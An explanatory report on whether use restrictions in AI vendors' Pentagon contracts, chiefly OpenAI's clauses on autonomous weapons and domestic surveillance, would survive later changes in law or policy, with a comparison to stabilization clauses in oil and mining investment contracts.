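# Locking AI use restrictions into government contracts against future changes in law

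## What AI vendors restrict, and what kinds of later change could undo it

Companies that sell AI systems to governments often include use restrictions, which are contract terms that forbid certain uses of the system or set conditions on them. A company might prohibit mass surveillance of the country's own residents, or require a person to approve every attack before the system carries it out (a human-in-the-loop requirement). Unlike most customers, a government can later change the laws and military policies that were in place when it signed the contract.

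On 28 February 2026, OpenAI published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) to explain its new deal to supply models to the Pentagon for classified work. (The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025.) The post addresses the question "What if the government just changes the law or existing DoW policies?" OpenAI answered that the contract refers to the surveillance and autonomous weapons rules as they stood at the time of the agreement, so any use of its systems must meet those standards even if the rules later change. Two days later, the research lab Answer.AI questioned this approach in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026).

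OpenAI named three uses it would not accept: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. Anthropic refused to allow the first two, which led to a long dispute with the Pentagon. On weapons, at least, such restrictions prohibit something the law does not. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy, contrary to many news reports, does not prohibit the military from developing or using lethal autonomous weapons.

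### Who can change which rule

The parties that matter here are the vendor, the agency that buys (usually the Pentagon), Congress and the president. Some of the texts they control are much easier to rewrite than others.

Statutes are the slowest kind of restriction to change. Both houses of Congress must pass any change, and the president must sign it unless two thirds of each house override a veto. Congress usually puts rules for the military in the National Defense Authorization Act, an annual defense policy bill. Officials can't waive a statute merely because it is inconvenient, though they can often find ways around parts of it. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which needs authorization from Congress. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that planners intend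 for the secretary to "delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act.

A president can issue or replace a memorandum with one signature. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in national security. It rescinded and replaced a memorandum that President Biden had signed about twenty months earlier, in October 2024, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. Agencies must carry out NSPM-11 consistently with applicable law. It also states that it gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a vendor could not sue the government for ignoring it.

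The department directive, an order the Pentagon gives itself, ranks below that. The deputy secretary of defense approved the current directive on autonomous weapons, and no outside body had to agree. *All Lawful Use*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, correctly points out that the department can change its own policies at will but can't change laws. Congress has required the department to report some decisions, but these requirements don't give Congress a veto. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the secretary must tell the congressional defense committees about any change to this directive within 30 days and give reasons, and a later law requires notice of waivers too.

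A contract doesn't fit into this ranking, because it can forbid things that every statute, memorandum and directive allows, though it can't authorize anything a statute prohibits. In principle neither side can alter it alone, so a vendor might prefer it to a policy that one official can rewrite. The US government's unusual powers to alter or end its contracts weaken that advantage. If both sides agree, a contract can change faster than anything else on the list. OpenAI and the Pentagon, for example, added new language on surveillance by 2 March, within days of reaching their agreement.

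### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The weapons question centers on the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), first issued in November 2012 and reissued on 25 January 2023. Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets on its own after someone switches it on, with no more input from an operator. A semi-autonomous system attacks only the particular targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has chosen.

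Its best-known sentence requires both types to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Much of the rest concerns testing. Developers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts, and that it completes its engagements within the time and area the commander intended. A weapon that can't do so must break off or request more input from an operator. Later software changes require further tests to check that critical safety features still work.

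The directive also requires a senior review for most autonomous weapons. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development. They review it again before the military fields it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are certain operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks. The deputy secretary may waive the review in cases of "urgent military need."

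The directive's policy and review sections do not require a human in the loop, although people often describe the directive that way, including some at the Pentagon. A defense official told the news site NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgment over the use of force means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it.

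Suppose a commander studies an area, concludes that only enemy armor is likely to be there, and sends in a weapon that will search for tanks for the next hour. The commander has exercised judgment, even though the weapon may then destroy several tanks without anyone approving the individual strikes. Under a human-in-the-loop requirement, a person would have to approve each one. The directive's senior review process suggests that the directive does not require this, since the review exists to approve weapons that choose their own targets, and officials would have very little to review if a human had to approve every strike.

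The word "appropriate" is also deliberately loose. A 2018 US government white paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls it "a flexible term" whose meaning can vary between weapons, types of warfare and even functions within one weapon. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office in charge of the 2023 revision, told reporters at the time that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Both points matter for a contract like OpenAI's, which bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or policy "requires human control."

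The directive also leaves out cyber operations and any autonomous system that is not a weapon system. AI companies mostly sell software that analyzes intelligence, suggests targets and helps to plan operations, and whether such software is part of a weapon is disputed. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. If such software doesn't count as one, a company that relies on the directive to govern its model may be relying on a rule that never applied to it.

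### The two orders of 2026

Before OpenAI signed its contract, the Department of War (2026) had already told its components to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." This was in an artificial intelligence strategy dated 9 January 2026, which also ordered the under secretary for acquisition to put standard "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts within 180 days, a deadline that passed on 8 July. An "any lawful use" clause lets the government use the system for anything the law permits. OpenAI's contract has a version of this clause ("all lawful purposes"), followed by the restrictions the company negotiated.

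The same strategy set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements," and listed testing and certification among the areas where blockers had to be removed. As written, that authority seems broad enough to cover a testing rule that exists only in a directive, so the board could waive a department policy without anyone rewriting it.

NSPM-11 then gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, and required it to review the directive every year after that. Reviews had been much less frequent. When the directive was updated in 2023, Horowitz said the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, and he described the changes as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" (Breaking Defense, 2023). A vendor that signs a multi-year contract now has to expect the policy to be reviewed for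 possible changes several times before the contract ends.

NSPM-11 requires only that the update's content respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's general policy, which includes "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment." A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth, worried that such a hasty revision could speed up fielding, compress testing or curtail commanders' ability to exercise human judgment (Gallego, 2026). Horowitz was calmer, telling NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons.

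It is still impossible to say who was right. In late July, while the update was pending, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* urged the Pentagon to use it to tighten its terms. As of early December 2026, three months after the deadline, no revised text appears to be public. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the revision without releasing it, since the law requires it to notify the defense committees but not the public. The January 2023 version remains the latest public one.

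### Four kinds of later change

If the revised directive drops one of the two senior reviews, or shortens the tests, as Gallego feared, the Pentagon could field a weapon that its own policy had previously held back. The looser rule would permit that use, but it would not oblige an AI company to let its model run the weapon. A restriction in the company's contract loosens with the rule only if the contract defines the restriction by reference to the rule. An "any lawful use" clause with nothing added is the extreme case, because the vendor has agreed in advance to every loosening.

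Rules can also tighten. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft of the annual defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The draft would write the directive's review process into statute and define human judgment in more detail. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it off, and the system would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The draft would also forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It was not yet law, and NOTUS found that even this bill did not specify what the required judgment would look like.

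Tightening the law in this way does the vendor no obvious harm. A contract that fixed its standards by the 2023 directive might not pick up the stricter ones, but the Pentagon would have to obey the statute whatever the contract said. The larger effect is that the deputy secretary could not change a review process set by statute. Horowitz told NOTUS that a law on human decisions about force is a place "where Congress could make a difference."

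A new rule may instead leave the limits on weapons unchanged and forbid vendors to add their own, as the January strategy does. A company's refusal still has some effect after the government loosens its limits, but under a policy like this one, refusing disqualifies the company. An instruction to Pentagon officials can't rewrite a contract that a company has already signed, so the officials have to ask for an amendment, and the company may decline. Anthropic did decline, and the Arms Control Association describes what followed in February and March as "unprecedented coercive actions." NSPM-11 also restricts vendors. It bars them from keeping the power to disable a system and orders an end to contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

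Finally, the government may compel a company to supply its product. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to let the president require companies to accept defense orders and fill them ahead of others. A government that used such a power against an AI company would no longer need the company's consent, which is what gives a use restriction its force. It is a separate legal question whether such an order could also demand a model without its usual safeguards. If it could, the terms of an earlier contract would probably give the company little protection.

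### Three questions to ask of any safeguard

Vendors and their lawyers have several devices for keeping a restriction in place despite changes like these. The devices have different effects that are easily confused, so it helps to ask three questions about each. Is the government still bound by the promise after the change? Does it face any consequences for breaking the promise? Does anything prevent the restricted use?

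OpenAI's published answers address survival, breach and prevention. On survival, the company says its contract refers to the rules "as they exist today." On breach, it says it could terminate the contract, as it could any other. The Pentagon would then lose a supplier and OpenAI a customer, but termination would not guarantee compensation. OpenAI's claims about prevention rest on running the models only on cloud servers, keeping control of the safety software around them, and having its own security-cleared engineers work alongside the government.

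Whether a restriction still binds the government is a separate question from whether it prevents the restricted use. The Pentagon might still be bound by a restriction but break it, lose the supplier, and continue with another company's model. Or the contractual promise might lapse while the vendor's software still blocked the request.

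## How the wording of a restriction decides whether it survives a rule change

Contracts often mention a law without specifying which version applies. A static reference means the text on a fixed date, so later amendments don't affect what the contract requires. A moving reference means whatever text is in force when the parties perform the contract. For example, a lease that requires the tenant to follow "the building code" would normally include later amendments, unless it specified "the building code in force on 1 March 2026".

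OpenAI's assurance about future changes depends on its contract having static references. The company has published only excerpts of that contract, so outside lawyers have had to argue from a few sentences.

### The weapons clause, phrase by phrase

The first sentence of the clause lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes," provided the use is consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols." None of these phrases is tied to a date. In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, Jeremy Howard and Luke Versweyveld take "lawful" to mean lawful at the time of use, which is surely the ordinary reading. If Congress banned some military use of AI next year, the Pentagon could hardly continue that use on the grounds that it was lawful when OpenAI signed.

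They also think the rest of the sentence adds very little. "Applicable law" repeats "lawful," and the military decides its own operational requirements. None of the protocols are well established yet, and OpenAI would struggle to show that the military isn't allowed to write them itself.

The published restriction says the Pentagon will not use OpenAI's system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." The ban therefore applies only where another rule requires human control. It would have been unconditional if OpenAI had ended the sentence after "weapons." The clause gives no date to fix which version of the other rule applies, and the present tense of "requires" suggests the version in force when the system is used. If the Pentagon stops requiring human control of a weapon, the restriction no longer covers that weapon.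 The same sentence covers other high-stakes decisions only if they require a human decision-maker's approval "under the same authorities."

OpenAI's restriction may exclude little even today, because Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment, not human control. The procedures for a particular weapon might still require control. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drones made by the defense company Anduril, which can carry out a whole mission alone, although operators reportedly make the final decision on each attack. If the Pentagon required this in a written procedure, and if that procedure counted as "Department policy," the restriction would cover a model that directed the drone. But it would do so only until somebody rewrote the procedure, which is easier than rewriting a directive.

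The last sentence helps OpenAI most. It begins "Per DoD Directive 3000.09 (dtd 25 January 2023)," and requires AI used in systems with full or partial autonomy to "undergo rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before deployment. The directive is the only policy in the published excerpts that is cited with the date of a particular version. Whether the date has any legal effect depends on two points of contract law.

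Incorporation by reference lets the parties make an outside document part of their contract without copying it out. US courts require express and clear language that identifies the document and shows that the parties meant to adopt its terms. A date helps identify the directive, but it doesn't show that the Pentagon agreed to be bound by that version for the life of the contract. Howard and Versweyveld conclude that the sentence incorporates nothing, but they cite no case on this point. The cases they do cite concern later changes in law.

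A restriction's effect also depends on whether it is a recital or a promise. A recital states background, such as "the buyer operates three hospitals." A court may use it to interpret the rest of the contract, but the buyer doesn't breach the contract by closing a hospital. Howard and Versweyveld regard the dated sentence as a statement of fact about what the current directive requires. The word "per" supports their reading because it normally means "according to," so the duty comes from the directive and the contract only describes it.

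There is also a reasonable argument that the wording preserves the 2023 text. "Must undergo" expresses an obligation, the sentence is among the agreement's working terms, and courts try to avoid readings that leave a term with no effect. The parties had no need to specify the version if they only wanted to note that a testing policy existed, although officials often cite directives by date out of habit. The blogger thezvi, who was otherwise critical of OpenAI's account, saw a case for this reading in *A Tale of Three Contracts*. Astral Codex Ten also acknowledged the date, but objected that it would at best contradict "all lawful purposes" once the rules changed. Courts usually resolve such conflicts by giving specific terms more weight than general ones, which would favor OpenAI.

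Even if OpenAI won this argument, it would secure only a testing requirement. The sentence that includes a date requires the Pentagon to check that a system performs as intended in realistic environments. That could help if a revised directive shortened the tests, but the sentence doesn't require human approval. Howard and Versweyveld note that the 2023 directive already allows autonomous weapons that pass the tests. A fixed standard would matter most for OpenAI's position on weapons in the sentence about human control, which has no date.

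### What OpenAI intended

After the announcement, a user on X asked which provision expressly referred to the laws and policies in effect that day. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, quoted the clause in reply. The user then asked whether the Pentagon understood "applicable law" to mean the law at signing or at the time of the action. Mulligan answered that OpenAI had meant "the law applicable at the time the contract is signed." According to Astral Codex Ten, the company's chief strategy officer made a similar statement.

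The user had asked about the Pentagon's understanding, but Mulligan described OpenAI's. US courts generally look at what the words would mean to a reasonable reader and at what both sides understood, so one party's private intention matters little. Drafts or emails in which Pentagon negotiators accepted the same meaning would help OpenAI a good deal, but none are public. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department attorney, suggested in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* that the company and the Pentagon may understand the contract differently, which he called "a bad position to be in."

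Most other outside lawyers have been skeptical too. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by Howard and Versweyveld, saw only two real restrictions in the February text: the Pentagon has to follow the law and its own policy, and it can change that policy whenever it wants. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, agreed with an OpenAI employee that everything after "all lawful use" is mostly "window dressing." Carson co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. The national security lawyer consulted by Astral Codex Ten's anonymous contributors also doubted that the permitted uses would stay the same if the law changed.

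In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman was more cautious about the supposed freeze, writing that the public can't assess it without the full agreement. Howard and Versweyveld also allow that OpenAI might have an explicit clause it chose not to publish, though this would surprise them because the company presumably released the language that best supported its case. OpenAI itself is still the main source of clear support for its reading.

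Tillipman's main concern is who interprets the rules. OpenAI's limits refer to laws and policies that the government itself applies, so any agreement between the two sides on what those rules mean lasts only until the government changes its view. A static reference wouldn't solve this, because it fixes a rule's wording but not its interpretation. Jake Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, recalls that Justice Department memos from 2001 approved dragnet surveillance of Americans. The department later revoked them as unsound, but executive officials treated them as law for years.

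National security law leaves unusually wide room for reinterpretation. The blog post *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* explains that courts have decided too few cases in this area to make clear what is illegal, especially where the technology is new. Even if a contract applied every statute as it stood on the day of signing, the Pentagon's lawyers would therefore still have a lot to decide.

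### A contract can be stricter than the law

Howard and Versweyveld support their reading of the text with the broader argument that a government can't bind itself against its own later laws, citing Supreme Court cases that include *Mottley* and *Winstar*. They argue that OpenAI's interpretation would in effect limit what Congress could do about autonomous weapons.

This argument is much weaker when the rules loosen. In *Mottley*, a new statute prohibited what a railroad had promised to do, so the railroad couldn't both obey the statute and keep its promise. A directive that drops a human-approval step doesn't order the Pentagon to use OpenAI's model without human approval, so the Pentagon can follow the directive and keep its stricter promise. Congress can still legislate, and the military can still run the weapon on another company's software. The paper suggests that the Pentagon would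 hesitate to support a law that contradicted its own contract, but that wouldn't stop Congress from passing one.

Software licenses routinely restrict lawful behavior. No law prevents a firm from letting 200 employees use an accounting program, but a firm that has paid for 100 users has promised not to. The vendor can enforce that limit even if copyright law changes, because the limit is in the license. thezvi says such restrictions are normal in defense contracts and the demand for "all lawful use" was unusual. Howard and Versweyveld report that the experts they spoke to had never seen a freezing clause (a term under which only the law at signing applies) in a US government purchase. Both can be true, since a limit on how the customer uses a product is not a freezing clause.

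The critics therefore have a strong case against the wording OpenAI published, even without the broader argument about sovereignty. Their case doesn't rule out better wording. Astral Codex Ten makes the same distinction when it objects to contracts that guarantee only lawful use instead of "hard-coding some particular standard."

### One rule change, four clauses

Suppose a 2023 Pentagon directive requires an operator to approve every target before a weapon attacks it. (The real Directive 3000.09 has no such general rule.) An AI company sells the Pentagon a model that can direct weapons and wants to keep the approval step. Two years later, the Pentagon issues a revised directive that drops this requirement. The table compares four ways the company might have written its restriction.

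| Type of clause | Example | Does the contract still require approval after the revision? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving reference | "The Department will not use the system to attack a target without human approval where Department policy requires that approval." | No. The policy no longer requires it. | The Pentagon can remove the limit by changing its policy. |
| Dated recital | "Per the 2023 directive, an operator must approve every target." | Probably not. A court may treat the sentence as a description of the old policy. | The company has to persuade a court that the sentence is a promise. |
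| Dated text made binding | "The parties incorporate the attached 2023 directive. The Department will follow it when using the system, even if it later amends or replaces the directive." | Yes, subject to any exceptions in the 2023 text. | The old directive's waivers and vague terms become part of the contract too. |
| Self-contained ban | "The Department will not use the system to attack a target unless a person has approved that target, even if law or policy would allow it." | Yes. | The parties have to define "approved" and other key words themselves. |

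OpenAI's sentence on human control closely resembles the moving reference. Its sentence on testing is either a dated recital or a weak attempt at a binding dated text, and the difference between those two may be only a few words. Unlike the binding version in the table, OpenAI's published sentence on testing doesn't state that the Pentagon will follow the old directive or what happens if a new one appears.

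A vendor that incorporates a whole directive into its contract gets the exceptions along with the safeguards. A contract that adopted the 2023 directive as written would presumably also adopt the deputy secretary's power to waive the senior review, so the Pentagon could skip most of that review without breaching the contract. The directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" would also remain as flexible as before. A vendor that wants just one of the directive's requirements would do better to copy that requirement alone into the contract.

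The self-contained ban avoids this but depends more on its own definitions. A person who clicks "approve" after a brief glance has arguably approved the target. Laperruque warns of systems that have a human in the loop "in name only," citing Lavender, an Israeli targeting system whose operators spent less than a minute reviewing the targets it generated. A careful clause might specify what the reviewer must see and check. It might also require a separate decision for each target, since otherwise the Pentagon could argue that approving a mission approves every target in it.

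If a later directive instead tightened the rules by requiring two approvals per target, the moving reference would incorporate the change and the other three clauses would not, which would do the vendor little harm.

### The surveillance wording

The paragraph on intelligence work that OpenAI published on 28 February relies on outside rules throughout. It requires any handling of private information to comply with the Fourth Amendment (which bans unreasonable searches), the National Security Act of 1947, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), Executive Order 12333 and "applicable DoD directives." The years are part of the statutes' names and don't tie the paragraph to the original text. Congress has amended both acts many times. A president can amend Executive Order 12333, the main order on intelligence gathering, without Congress, and the Pentagon writes its own directives.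 thezvi was "very confident" that the paragraph doesn't preserve the current wording of the rules.

A static reference to the law of February 2026 would not have achieved OpenAI's stated aim, because it would have preserved the government's freedom to buy data along with the limits on surveillance. The company said that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal, and that the contract makes explicit that lawful use doesn't cover it. But some practices that most people would call mass surveillance are legal, at least in the government's view. Agencies buy location and browsing data from commercial brokers and search it without a warrant. Mulligan told an X user that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to obtain or analyze commercial data at scale, but The Intercept pointed out that a declassified 2022 report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence describes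 agencies, including the Pentagon, doing this.

On 2 March, OpenAI added wording that, "consistent with applicable laws," the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of US persons and nationals. According to a second sentence, the Pentagon understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including through the purchase or use of commercial personal data. This comes much closer to a self-contained ban than the earlier wording because it names an activity that the government considers lawful. Carson thought it would go beyond current law if both sides applied it in good faith. Bullock called it a significant improvement on surveillance but said it doesn't address autonomous weapons.

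Whether the ban would survive a change in surveillance law depends heavily on its opening words, "Consistent with applicable laws." Tillipman thinks they might simply reinforce the ban, or they might limit it to surveillance that the law already forbids, so that loosening the law would also loosen the ban. She leans toward the second reading because OpenAI's agreement generally ties its limits to legal authorities that the government interprets. The head of Howard's law firm also thought that what counts as "applicable laws" could still change.

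The mention of commercial data is a good argument against that reading. If the ban covered only illegal surveillance, the parties would have had little reason to add purchased data, which the government believes it may lawfully use. A court that tried to give effect to every phrase would probably conclude that the ban goes further than the law. If so, the ban could survive a change in the statutes, and would be more likely to do so than the weapons clause.

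The ban may still cover less than it appears to. Laperruque and Tillipman both worry about the word "intentionally," since the government often describes its collection of Americans' data as incidental to some other purpose. Laperruque cites US Special Operations Command's purchase of location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of them were American, the military would have obtained sensitive data on nearly a million Americans, arguably without intending to track any of them.

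The word "surveillance" is also open to interpretation. The government has long maintained that it covers only the collection of data, not later searches of data the government already holds. Carson imagined that an "evil" Pentagon general counsel could argue that running purchased location records through OpenAI's model is data analysis, and that a one-off search for people who visited a particular mosque is neither "tracking" nor "monitoring" because it doesn't continue over time. Carson wasn't sure anyone would interpret the contract this way. But the Pentagon could do so later without amending any statute or directive, and a static reference wouldn't prevent this.

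OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the services without a new agreement. OpenAI didn't publish the wording of this commitment, and Carson told The Intercept that he didn't believe it was in the contract. If the commitment is there, it may be the most durable part of the March changes, because it depends on who uses the system rather than on what surveillance law permits. Laperruque asks whether an intelligence agency could get around it by having another part of the Pentagon run its requests.

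### What other companies agreed to

Anthropic's earlier contract seems to have been more direct. thezvi, relying partly on private sources, reported that the 2025 agreement explicitly prohibited mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons without a human in the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. It had no "all lawful use" clause. Tillipman describes Anthropic's own account slightly differently, saying that its Pentagon contracts had never included these two purposes as use cases. Leaving a use off a list is weaker than banning it if another clause grants broad permission. Without the contract's text, we can't tell which description is more accurate.

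Neither arrangement would have loosened automatically along with Directive 3000.09, which may be why the Pentagon asked Anthropic for an amendment.

The failed negotiations also show that a clause can leave the decision to the government even if it doesn't refer to outside rules. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, described proposed language under which the Pentagon would ensure appropriate human oversight and keep the ability to override or disable the system "as appropriate." Anthropic's lawyers regarded those two words as an escape hatch, according to thezvi. If the Pentagon decided an override switch was inappropriate, perhaps because an enemy might exploit it, the clause would no longer require one, even if no law or directive had changed.

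Much less is public about Google and the other vendors. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put technology from eight companies on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, the startup Reflection, and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had disclosed only that the terms allowed "lawful operational use." She asked for the full text of all eight contracts, whether their terms were identical, and whether OpenAI's language had changed since February. Google may have negotiated its own limits, but the public record doesn't show whether it did.

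The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes more than 400 pages since released through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. They cover deals that the Pentagon signed with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, along with later amendments, and many are heavily redacted. Only one document, an OpenAI amendment dated 27 February 2026, covers use on classified networks. Its readable parts include a clause that places OpenAI engineers with military units, but the government blacked out the whole section headed "System Oversight." The released Google and xAI documents have no such section, but that may mean little because The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements.

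The amendment also has a section on testing and refining OpenAI's "Mission Models," but the government redacted all of that section's text. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) found the same heading in another version of the contract, with a passage about "minimal refusal rates" that OpenAI and the Pentagon say was only a draft. OpenAI's spokesperson says the signed agreement reflects all three of the company's restrictions.

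Neither of these articles quotes a limit on weapons or surveillance from the released pages, so they don't confirm or contradict the excerpts that OpenAI published. The unreleased text could easily change the analysis. For example, if it defines "applicable law" as the law in force on 27 February 2026, OpenAI's reading of that phrase would be correct.

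## How stabilization clauses work in investment contracts

For decades, oil and mining companies have used stabilization clauses to tie their contracts to the law of a particular date. A stabilization clause is a term in a contract between an investor and a state that protects the investor from later changes in law.

Suppose a company spends 500 to build a mine that will earn 100 a year, after running costs, for ten years. As soon as the mine opens, the government introduces a tax that takes 60 of the 100. The company will get back only 400 of its 500, but it will keep operating because closing the mine would leave it with nothing, and it can't move the mine to another country. The company has most of its bargaining power before it invests and loses it afterwards, which writers on investment call the "obsolescence bargain". *Fiscal Stabilization in Oil and Gas Contracts* (Mansour and Nakhle,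 2016) cites a World Bank count of more than 30 countries that revised petroleum contracts or whole tax regimes between 1999 and 2010, when oil prices moved sharply.

An investor who expects this will demand better terms at the start or stay away, so governments also have reason to offer protection. Chile, for example, let foreign investors choose between a 42% tax rate guaranteed for ten years and a 35% rate that might change. Andrea Shemberg (2008) explains in *Stabilization Clauses and Human Rights* that lenders often want protection too, especially if the project's revenue is the only source of repayment.

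### Freezing the law or the contract

Under a freezing clause, only the law at signing applies to the project. *Risk Mitigation in International Petroleum Contracts* (Bowman, 2020) quotes Libya's 1955 model oil concession, which was to be interpreted under "the Petroleum Law and the Regulations in force at the time" Libya granted it. The concession paired this static reference with an explicit rule that later amendments would not affect the company's rights without its consent.

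A freezing clause applies when the state tries to impose a new law on the project. The company can keep following the old rules without asking the state for anything, and a lawyer for investors told Shemberg that investors often do this. If the new law is a tax, for example, and the tax office insists on collecting it, the state has broken its promise and the company can claim damages. The state can still pass the law and apply it to everyone else. Bowman thinks it inconceivable today that arbitrators would try to make a government repeal a law.

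Under an ordinary choice-of-law clause, such as "Algerian law governs this contract," later changes in the law apply to the contract. However, Algeria's 2002 model contract also named the country's 1986 hydrocarbons law and the 1991 amendments by number and date, and Bowman treats that as a partial freeze. This gives some support to OpenAI's argument that the date in its testing clause matters. But the Algerian dates appeared in the clause that set the governing law, where a reader would expect them to have legal effect.

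An intangibility clause forbids the state to change the contract without the company's consent. A 1937 concession in Muscat and Oman, for example, allowed "no alteration" unless the Sultan and the company jointly agreed. Canadian Mining Journal's *International investment regimes, Part 2* describes the effect as freezing the contract rather than the law. If the contract sets a royalty of 5% and a decree raises it to 8%, the state has to get the company's consent or break the contract. The clause may be less useful against a new rule on a subject the contract doesn't mention, such as pollution.

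An intangibility clause requires both sides to agree to any change in the contract. Almost every commercial contract has a similar requirement for amendments, but Bowman argues that the clause is more than boilerplate in a state contract, given the history of these clauses and the other protections that usually surround them. Ghana's 2006 agreement for an offshore oil area left little doubt on this point, because it treated any legislative or administrative act that purported to vary the company's rights as a breach by the state.

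### Letting the law change and paying for it

An economic equilibrium clause lets the state change the law but requires it to restore the investor's financial position. The investor obeys the new law and then asks for compensation. Esso's 1993 contract with Nigeria's state oil company shows the usual steps. The clause applies when a change in Nigerian law, or in an agency's guidelines, "materially and adversely affects" the company's rights or economic benefits. Both sides must then use their best efforts to agree on changes to the contract that make up for the loss. If they haven't agreed within 90 days of the new rule taking effect, either side can go to arbitration, and the arbitrators' decision automatically modifies the contract.

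Shemberg found that some clauses only require the parties to negotiate in good faith, and it is unclear whether a company could win money in arbitration if those talks failed. The parties can choose the form of compensation. The state might pay cash, cut another tax, let a power company charge more for electricity, or extend the contract.

A hybrid clause also requires the state to restore the investor's position, but it lists an exemption from the new law as one way to do it. Some hybrids require the state to try an exemption first. In Shemberg's example, the parties had to make every effort to release a joint venture "completely or partially" from a harmful change, or otherwise soften its effects. Other writers use "hybrid" for any contract that combines several kinds of clause. *International Energy Contracts and Cross-Border Pipeline Projects*, a 2006 article in an energy law journal,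 notes that when a contract has both freezing and equilibrium clauses, the equilibrium clause sometimes sets out what the state owes if it breaches the freezing clause.

Many oil contracts protect the foreign company's tax position more simply. The state oil company agrees to pay the foreign company's taxes out of its own share of the oil. In early Indonesian contracts, if the foreign company had to pay a tax itself, the state company reimbursed it within 60 days. A government that raises the tax collects the extra money from its own company, and so has little reason to raise it. Mansour and Nakhle report that some industry experts prefer this arrangement to a freezing clause, though it covers only taxes and royalties.

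### Calculating the compensation

Equilibrium clauses often leave the method of calculation open. A natural approach is to compare what the project would have earned under the old law with what it will earn under the new one:

Compensation = present value of cash flow under the old law − present value of cash flow under the new law

Present value is what future money is worth today. For a payment due in t years, it equals the payment divided by (1 + r)^t, where r is the discount rate. Suppose a mine has five years left and earns 100 a year. A new levy takes 20 a year, starting a year from now, and the discount rate is 10%.

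| Year | Cash flow, old law | Cash flow, new law | Loss | Loss in present value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 18.2 |
| 2 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 15.0 |
| 4 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 13.7 |
| 5 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 12.4 |
| Total | 500 | 400 | 100 | 75.8 |

The state would owe 75.8 today, or it could offset the levy by cutting another tax by 20 a year. Extending the contract is worth less than the face value of the extra income, because that income comes late. If the levy ended after year five, a sixth year at 100 would be worth only 56.4 today, so the company would need another four or five months to be fully compensated.

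The compensation depends heavily on the assumptions. At a discount rate of 15%, it falls to 67.0. If the company can deduct the levy from profits taxed at 30%, it loses only 14 a year after tax, and the compensation at a 10% discount rate is 53.1. Under some contracts, the company receives nothing until its loss passes a threshold.

Equilibrium clauses also require someone to calculate what the company would have owed under a tax system that no longer exists. Mansour and Nakhle point out that this makes them harder to administer than freezing clauses, and that companies are likely to have better information than governments. Some contracts let an independent expert check the company's figures.

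### What gives a clause its force

A state that can change its tax law can also change its law on stabilization clauses. When Algeria taxed exceptional oil profits in 2006, it declared any agreement to the contrary void. If Algerian courts made the final decision under Algerian law, a company's stabilization clause might give it no protection from the tax.

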